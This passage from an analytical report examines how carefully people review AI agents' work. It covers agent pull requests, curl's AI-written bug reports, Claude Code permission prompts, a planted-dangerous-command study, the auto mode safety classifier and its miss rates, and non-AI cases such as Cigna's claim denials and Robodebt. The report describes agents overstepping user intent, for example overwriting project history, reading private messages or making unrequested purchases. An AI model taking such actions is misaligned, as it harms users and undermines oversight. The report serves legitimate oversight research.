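Duma and colleagues don't make this split, but *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) does for the same dataset. It leaves out pull requests that were still open, which can have been only about 4% of the total. "No outside feedback" here means that nobody except AI bots and the account that opened the pull request commented on or reviewed it.

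| Who opened the pull request | Merged | No outside feedback | Closed without merging | No outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person working with an AI agent | 19,263 | 79% | 4,502 | 60% |
| An agent's own account | 4,751 | 2% | 3,845 | 1% |
| A person, without a known agent | 140,042 | 20% | 29,208 | 25% |

Across the two AI rows, about 18,000 pull requests received no outside feedback, and maintainers merged 85% of them.

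The difference between the two AI rows probably comes largely from how feedback is counted. When an agent opens a pull request from its own account, the person who requested it is treated as an outsider, so any remark they make counts as feedback, but their reading of the code doesn't count if they open the pull request from their own account. Much of the 79% may therefore be people checking their own agent's work and merging it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes this pattern in another set of agents' pull requests, where small teams had a single person check dozens of them. Such checks give some protection, but no second person reads the code, and the data don't show how often anyone had to undo or repair it after merging.

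When people with no earlier code in the project worked with an agent, 87% of their merged pull requests got no outside feedback, and merging took about four hours on average. Newcomers who wrote code without a known agent got more comments and reviews than almost anyone. Gao and colleagues suggest that agents may be handling easy tasks. Many of the newcomers who used agents may also not have been strangers to the project, since a stranger can't normally merge their own work. Gao and colleagues identified earlier contributors by username and didn't link different usernames belonging to the same person, so a maintainer with two accounts could look new.

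The two studies disagree on whether AI authorship itself reduces attention. In the table, merged pull requests by people working with agents were four times as likely to lack outside feedback as those written without agents. But when Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories with both agent and human pull requests, people visibly took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. In the repositories without a human comparison, the figure for agents works out to 10%. This suggests that the type of project matters a great deal. Agents may do much of their work in projects that one person runs and nobody comments on.

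AIDev dates from 2025, and agents have improved since. Amplifying, a little-known publisher that samples public GitHub records, found that 44% of merged agent pull requests in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer, as did 55% in July and August. The comparable figure from Gao and colleagues is about 64%. Amplifying's samples contain fewer than 300 pull requests each, and it selects repositories differently, so these numbers don't establish a trend.

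### curl and the flood of security reports

curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded it and works on it full-time, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that there are perhaps thirty billion installations. In a set of slides, Stenberg (2026) lists seven people on the security team, including himself.

Reports of security flaws, which people now find and write up with AI, overwhelmed the curl team. Starting in 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real flaws. *curl bug-bounty stats*, one of Stenberg's earlier posts, gives an average of about six reports a month, of which 15% were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 that share fell below 5% as people sent in flaws that AI had made up, so the team had to read more than twenty reports for each real vulnerability, up from six or seven.

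Stenberg ended curl's bounty on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive for made-up reports. At the same time, he moved reporting from HackerOne, a commercial platform, to GitHub. Reports dropped substantially, but it is impossible to tell which change was responsible. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. The drop did not last. By late May, Stenberg wrote, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

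The reports had also become much better, which was good for curl's users but gave the reviewers more to do. The team can close a made-up report once someone has debunked it, but for a real vulnerability someone also has to write a patch, find out when the fault first appeared, draft a public advisory and discuss it with the person who reported it. Stenberg, who already worked 50-hour weeks, was working more than ever, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about it. In terms of the review ratio, the team was trying to raise H to keep up with V, which a team of seven can't do indefinitely.

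In July 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) records only one report that month, which was sent to Stenberg's private address and which he ignored. The maintainers rested and worked through some of the pull requests that security work had delayed. Paying customers still got full service during the pause, so any company worried about it had a reason to buy a support contract, but none did. Because thousands of businesses depend on curl, this is small but telling evidence on whether such projects can buy more capacity.

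The relief was temporary. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg explains that since October 26 the team has required people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of past reports would have qualified. He concedes that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit what they read, but he hopes to spread the work over more people.

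In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl's maintainers, who had signed up for the service, 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about. By the old measure, which counts only vulnerabilities, 11% of the reports were real, but 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing, and eleven of those bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. The team had also raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so the 11% isn't comparable with earlier rates.

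### Ronacher's case for throttling

In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) argues that projects receiving more contributions than they can review should restrict what comes in. Writing code used to take more effort than reviewing it, so people who did both rarely produced more than they could check. With AI agents, writing code now takes less effort than reviewing it. When work arrives faster than people can finish it, the backlog keeps growing, and making room for a longer one doesn't help. OpenClaw, an open-source project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote in February. Many pull requests in such a queue become worthless because the surrounding code changes until they no longer fit, or because their authors lose interest.

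Ronacher borrows two remedies from engineering: back-pressure, which makes senders slow down, and load shedding, which drops some of the work. He also considers having machines review what machines write while people rubber-stamp the results in the morning, but he objects that a machine can't be accountable. As long as a person answers for the software, that person has to understand it. He admits that he doesn't know what will happen if the pace keeps rising, and that projects may have to give in.

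The argument is convincing for maintainers who insist on understanding what they merge, but it doesn't show that everyone will. The company that He and colleagues studied let more work through without human review, and its queue got shorter.

Pi, an open-source coding agent that Mario Zechner created and Ronacher helps to run, applies both remedies. Software closes every pull request and every issue (a bug report or request) from a newcomer, and maintainers can reopen the good ones. According to *pi contributing philosophy*, maintainers can also approve a person by putting a short code in a comment. One code lets the person file issues in future, and another lets them submit pull requests as well. In *Pi Monorepo*, Zechner (2026) asked even approved contributors to keep to urgent matters from April 2 to 13, 2026, while he reworked the internals.

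In one 90-day period, Ronacher counted 3,145 issues and pull requests from outsiders. The software closed 2,504 of them, and maintainers reopened about 17% of those, a figure he considers something of an undercount, so up to two thirds of all submissions stayed closed. He thought some were good but most were bad, and many were clearly written with AI. Someone still has to look through the closed submissions to find the ones worth reopening, but under the rule nobody has to deal with every submission, and the backlog no longer grows by default.

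Other projects have stricter rules. In January 2026, Steve Ruiz announced that tldraw, a drawing tool, would automatically close pull requests from outsiders after an influx of poor AI-written ones. In *Stay away from my trash!* (2026), Ruiz explains that he writes code with AI himself and wasn't objecting to its use. tldraw still welcomes bug reports and requests. Ladybird, a browser engine, stopped taking public pull requests on June 5, according to *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026). Joplin, a note-taking app, accepts pull requests only from long-term contributors and closes newcomers' without review, citing limited capacity.

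A milder approach is to make contributors do more of the work. AutoGPT, a project for building agents, warned that it would close any pull request that didn't follow its template. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, agents began following the template before the project started enforcing it. A completed template saves the reviewer from asking for basic information, though it doesn't prove that the code is good.

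### What projects lose by closing

Pi's figures give a rough idea of the useful work at stake. If 17% of the automatically closed submissions deserved a second look, a project that never rechecked closed submissions would have lost about 425 such submissions in three months.

The loss of future maintainers could matter more. People usually become maintainers by submitting small changes, having them corrected and gradually earning trust. Godot Engine's *contribution policy 2026* describes how AI damages this process even when a project still accepts outside contributions. Reviewing is tedious, but the reviewers of Godot, a tool for making games, found it rewarding because they were teaching someone who might later join them. They find it much harder to give up their free time when their feedback goes to an AI and the contributor learns nothing. Godot is tightening its rules on AI while trying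 to stay open to newcomers.

Closing a project to newcomers reduces reviewers' workload now but may leave the project with fewer reviewers in a few years. When Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* appeared, someone who had contributed for a year had to ask whether they could continue. Latent Space's *pr not welcome* quotes a maintainer who wonders what happens to a project with a shrinking circle of developers when those developers go on vacation. Most of these restrictions are less than a year old, so it is too early to measure their effect on the number of reviewers.

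### Controlling the entrance

If a project controls what comes in, it can refuse contributions until its reviewers can keep up again. Projects mostly have this control over code. For example, tldraw can turn down a pull request without making its existing software any worse.

A vulnerability report differs from a code contribution because the flaw is already in the software. During the July pause, curl had almost no reports to review, so its ratio for security reports looked excellent, but any undiscovered flaws were still there. On September 15, six weeks after the pause ended, an Anthropic researcher reported one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg and his team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Under the July rules, the report would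 have had to wait until August unless it came through a paying customer. Curl can't just dismiss minor vulnerabilities either, because if it refuses to list a real one in CVE, the international catalogue of known security flaws, the person who found it can appeal and someone else can list it.

Restrictions on outsiders also don't limit maintainers' use of their own agents. Gao and colleagues found that the people who owned the most code in a project tended to open the most AI-assisted pull requests. Even among the more established half of contributors, 61% of merged AI-assisted pull requests had no outside feedback. Maintainers who reject all outside contributions can still produce more code with their agents than they can read. They have full control over that volume if they are willing to limit their own use of agents.

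## Do people still check when they must approve each action of an AI agent?

Company reviewers and volunteer maintainers usually see code after an agent has written it. The person running the agent can check earlier, because many agents stop and ask before they act. Each request, called a permission prompt, shows one proposed action, such as a command to run or a file to change, which the user can allow or refuse. In principle this is the best time to check, since refusing a mistaken action prevents the mistake.

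Most of the published figures concern Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network. It can read the project's files without asking. Until August 2026, new sessions normally started in this mode.

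Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that permission prompts require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of decisions each day, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) mentions hundreds in a single session. These are rough figures rather than averages. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the prompts, and one complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Judging 200 prompts at twenty seconds each would take a user more than an hour.

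Approval prompts can also be hard to judge. Most show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information a user needs may not be in the action itself. For example, sending a file to a colleague is harmless unless the agent copied something confidential into it ten steps earlier.

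### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same kinds of users and prompts.

Refusals did not become more common, even though many users had set up rules that let routine commands run without a prompt. Those rules should have left a higher proportion of questionable commands among the remaining requests. Perhaps people had become used to approving. Claude may also have become better at proposing sensible commands, so fewer deserved refusal.

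Users reject plans much more often than single commands, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic infers that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan shows what the agent is trying to do. But users often reject a plan just to get a better one, and they might dislike the proposed design without seeing any danger in it. The 39% rate shows that users are still willing to disagree with the agent, but we can't infer from it how many commands they should refuse.

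### Permissions that remove the prompt

Users can also avoid prompts by giving permission in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed a programming language such as Python to run freely, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can run almost any command from a Python program. These appear to be shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Anthropic puts the growth at about one percentage point a week.

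In addition, 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them.

The approval rate excludes actions that run under a standing permission, because they produce no prompt to approve or refuse. Someone who exempts most commands and approves 90% of the rest may therefore check far less than someone who is prompted for every command and approves 99% of them.

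Users who stop approving each action may still be watching the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from early 2026 in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. In a survey of 115 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. Interrupting works well when an agent goes wrong gradually, but less well when it can do the damage in a second, for example by deleting a database.

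### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic concedes that most approval prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many people are approving by reflex. The rate alone can't establish that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if only 2% deserved refusal.

The reasoning extends Naito's calculation of found and missed errors. Let p be the share of requests that deserve refusal, d the share of those that the user refuses, and f the share of harmless requests that the user refuses anyway. Then:

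refusal rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Anthropic has published the refusal rate, but nobody knows p for real sessions, and very different users can produce the same total. The figures below are invented.

| Invented user, 1,000 prompts | Deserve refusal | Of those, refused | Harmless ones refused | Approval rate | Share of bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and judges perfectly | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
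| Reads some prompts and skips others | 100 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 30% |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 3% |

Asking users how they behave helps only a little. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the survey's questions about prompts, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, a 97% approval rate could reflect a sensible policy of approving harmless requests quickly and stopping to check dangerous ones.

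These answers may be unreliable, because people tend to overestimate their own diligence, and Salerno and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and social media. A planted-error test measures d directly, because the experimenter knows which request was dangerous.

### One dangerous command each

Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

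The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action may run, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
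| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed the same. That 5% is close to the 3% of all prompts that real users refuse, so testers that far into a session may have barely distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

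Real users approve 97% of prompts and refuse 3%. If they caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the testers did, and never refused a harmless one, about 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous to produce that refusal rate, which is hard to believe. Either users are more careful in their own projects than the testers were, or most of their refusals have nothing to do with danger. For example, they might want the agent to try something else.

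### How far the result carries over

Anthropic published the study in the announcement that auto mode would replace manual approval as the default, so it had an interest in showing that prompts worked badly. That is no reason to dismiss a large study with a simple design, but the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. It also doesn't report how many harmless actions the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

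The artificial project probably made testers less careful. They had no files of their own to lose and might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas dangerous commands in real work can be subtler. The net effect of these differences is unknown, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work.

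The decline over a session is also less certain than it sounds. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report how many were in each group or whether the vendor chose the timing at random. People who reach 50 prompts may click faster than those who don't, or their tasks may produce many dull requests. Either could lower the catch rate even if nobody's attention declined.

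Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is consistent with the test, but users had chosen their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, where an agent has more chances to do serious damage, so the manual sessions may have been riskier already.

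People checked much better in a very different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

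Participants could evidently tell the two kinds apart, at least under favourable conditions. There were only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and they took less than two and a half minutes in total. Nearly four in five participants refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but 88% let it phone the airport, though nobody had asked it to. Participants may have seen some of what Yan counts as overreach as good service.

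### Why people miss dangerous requests

Psychologists have studied several ways people fail at this kind of checking, mostly in jobs such as watching radar screens or searching luggage.

People lose attention during long, dull monitoring, an effect called the decline of vigilance. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and respond whenever it made a double jump, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

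The testers' falling catch rate looks similar, although Anthropic measured it over prompts rather than minutes. But Mackworth's observers caught about 85% of the signals at first, while the testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Declining vigilance could explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but not the low starting rate.

People also tend to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, partly because they gave up searching sooner.

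This rare-target effect fits the Claude Code study better, since each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. It could also explain the decline, because someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, whether or not they are tired. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by varying the number of dangerous commands in sessions of the same length. Fatigue would lower the catch rate in all of them, while the rare-target effect would shrink as dangerous commands became more common.

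Yan's results are partly consistent with this. Unwanted actions made up 39% of the 18 requests, and participants caught far more of them than the testers did. But in a second group, a model handled the clearest cases and passed on only ten requests, seven of them unwanted. Participants in that group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than those who saw all 18 requests. It seems that once unwanted requests are common, increasing their share further doesn't help much.

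Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some students had a computer aid that flagged events needing a response, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

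Whether automation bias affected the testers is less clear. A permission prompt draws attention to the action, whereas the aid in Skitka and colleagues' study did not flag the events it missed. Testers may have approved the dangerous command because they trusted Claude, but they may equally have approved it without reading it. A comparison group that saw the same command from an unfamiliar colleague would help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include one.

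The evidence that experts defer to agents is more direct for other decisions. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical study of an invented farm advice programme. For each of several decisions, the researchers instructed each agent to favour one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. Analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agents had no influence.

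According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, even analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, and in 6% when it agreed. Both options were reasonable, however, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent also argued for its choice, which a permission prompt usually doesn't do. The trial shows that agents influence experts who are thinking about a decision, while the testers may not have been thinking about theirs.

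None of the older experiments produced a miss rate close to 86%. Their participants knew that their job was to find the signal, while the testers were trying to complete a coding task that prompts kept interrupting. Many testers probably never read the command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites earlier research in which few people paid attention to the permission screens that appear when they install an app. People do not necessarily ignore such requests out of laziness. If nearly every request is harmless and takes time to read, ignoring requests saves effort almost every time but has very bad consequences on a few occasions.

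An obvious response is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires, and argues that sending more actions for approval can make an agent less safe. Results from Yan's third group suggest that fewer prompts may not be enough. These participants first chose whether to allow, refuse or be asked about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Part of this difference would come from some stricter participants having already refused whole categories, so they weren't asked about them. But the group also blocked fewer unwanted actions overall. For most categories, participants had chosen "ask", which put off the decision until the prompt appeared.

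### The classifier that replaced the prompts

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans starting August 14. It has since become the usual starting mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

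In auto mode, harmless actions such as reading files and editing code inside the project go ahead without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier. A fast first stage decides whether to allow or block the action, and leans toward blocking. If it blocks the action, a slower second stage reasons through the case and can overrule the first. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect the decision. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

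Auto mode also sets aside the broadest standing permissions, including those that let an agent run any Python code. Switching to auto mode therefore increases checking for people who had granted such permissions, although a machine does the checking.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the March version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, but with so few cases the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found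 a much higher miss rate, particularly because the classifier didn't check some file edits.

Whether the change improves safety depends on what users did before. Anthropic acknowledged in March that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully read every prompt, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The classifier is clearly safer for people who had turned prompts off or who approved almost everything. The tester study suggests that many people approve almost everything, even if developers working on their own projects catch more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that testers caught.

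The change also gives people more finished work to check. Among business customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests, though this may be partly because keen users switched first. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its staff review the agents' pull requests in the morning. They can reject bad code, but they review it too late to stop a harmful command from running overnight.

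## How carefully do people check when a machine proposes decisions about other people?

A developer who approves a bad command often damages their own project, but when an official or a company doctor approves a bad decision about a stranger, it is the stranger who is harmed, and who may never learn that a machine proposed it. The reviewer has less reason to be careful and may not hear about the mistake. Three of the best-documented cases predate today's AI systems and involved simple rules, but they include figures that most of the coding studies lack, such as seconds spent per decision or later checks on whether the reviewer was right.

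### Insurance denials signed in batches

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to decide which bills for cheap tests and treatments to pay. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the bill goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require such a review before an insurer can reject a claim on medical grounds.

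In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters relied on internal records and on former employees, who said the doctors never opened a patient's file. One former doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna expected its doctors to spend far longer on other work. Its dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorisation (a request to approve treatment in advance), according to a follow-up article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Doctors complained that this was too short. Four minutes for each PxDx denial would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full-time for the two months. A bill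 for a vitamin test is simpler than a prior authorisation, but even one minute per denial would have taken 5,000 hours.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which also suggests that the checks were very short. Even a doctor who did nothing else during working hours would have had only about ten seconds for each claim.

Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a process for paying doctors faster. In a longer statement, Cigna said PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and issues denials that make up less than 1% of all the company's claims. Cigna said the check takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that most patients owe nothing extra. It also said a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to *Cigna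 hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, from the trade publisher Becker's.

These points are relevant to how much harm PxDx could do, but they don't contradict the 1.2-second figure. A limit of 50 claims per batch doesn't limit how many batches a doctor can sign in an hour.

PxDx also let Cigna deny many claims it would previously have paid without review, because a denial now cost almost nothing to issue. Former executives told ProPublica that a properly processed denial can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. The company estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

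Nobody outside the company knows how many of the denials were wrong, because an error normally comes to light only if someone appeals. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal. Across all insurers, customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to federal data cited by PBS News Hour. One Cigna patient, himself a doctor, appealed a denial over a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

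Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the company argued that its doctors did so by using the system. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm may make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, under the patients' allegations, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the algorithm either.

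The word "allegedly" matters because a judge at that stage assumes that the facts in a complaint are true. The judge also found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm. According to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026 and the lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The filing also mentions a parallel case in Connecticut. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

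### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, a government programme to recover welfare overpayments, also used simple automation, not AI. A computer compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people on benefits had declared each fortnight. If the two didn't match, the government asked the person to explain. If the person gave no explanation that the government accepted, it divided the annual income evenly across the year and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

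That method gives wrong results for anyone with irregular work. For example, a worker might earn A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then lose her job and correctly declare no income while she claims benefits from January to June. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight of the tax year, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

Before the scheme, staff looked into these discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips. The responsible department said they completed about 20,000 reviews a year. Robodebt removed most of that work and left people to find their own payslips, some of them years old. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly fifty times the earlier rate, though not every letter led to a debt.

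Having an official glance at each letter would not have helped much, because an averaged income looks plausible and only the payslips show that it is wrong. The time needed for a proper check, Naito's L, therefore has to include the time to obtain evidence, which can be much longer than the time to read the case.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, in its *Report* (2023), called the scheme "crude and cruel" and traced how officials pressed on despite warnings. The main dates, including the later compensation, are these:

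| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging doesn't fit the law |
| September 2016 | The scheme reaches full scale |
| December 2016 | Complaints about false debts spread in the press |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging alone can't prove a debt; the department doesn't appeal, and continues |
| November 2019 | The government stops relying on averaging alone and concedes a test case |
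| May 2020 | The government promises to refund A$721 million |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a settlement with A$112 million in compensation |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay a further A$475 million |

The public noticed the error within about three months of the full launch, and some officials had known of the legal problem before the scheme began. The government took about three more years to concede the point and promised refunds six months after that. The missing human checks explain how so many false debts went out, but not why the scheme continued after people had found the fault.

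### Doctors who overrule the computer

The pattern is reversed in hospitals, where doctors dismiss most of the warnings that prescribing software gives them about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly. As with PxDx, these warnings mostly come from fixed rules.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. Experts in these studies judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides to be appropriate. With ranges this wide, a hospital can infer very little from an override rate alone about how carefully its doctors read warnings.

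An override can be justified when the software lacks context. It may warn about an allergy the patient turned out not to have, or about two similar drugs when the doctor is switching from one to the other. Nanji and colleagues (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, found that doctors overrode 73% of warnings and that about 60% of those overrides were appropriate. That is roughly 440 justified and 290 unjustified overrides per 1,000 warnings. The share varied widely by type of warning, with reviewers approving 98% of the overrides of duplicate-drug warnings but only 2% of the overrides of advice to change a drug because of poor kidney function.

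Unjustified overrides can put patients at risk. Wong and colleagues (2018) followed intensive care patients in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* and judged 82% of overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed about 3 in 100 of the appropriate overrides and 16 or 17 in 100 of the inappropriate ones. At these rates, more than half of the actual or potential harm followed the 18% of overrides that were inappropriate.

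The evidence that overwork causes people to miss warnings is mixed. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue...*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians. The clinicians became less likely to accept a reminder as they received more of them, especially repeats about the same patient. Workload itself had no clear effect. If that holds more widely, giving each reviewer more time would help less than removing pointless warnings. However, the study was observational, and none of its clinicians had to work nearly as fast as Cigna's doctors.

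A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers were careless, and the hospital studies show that people who often overrule a machine may be dismissing its warnings automatically. To find out how carefully people had checked, the hospital researchers had to go back to individual patients' records and judge each decision, an approach Chan and colleagues propose for AI companies.

### Studies with current AI

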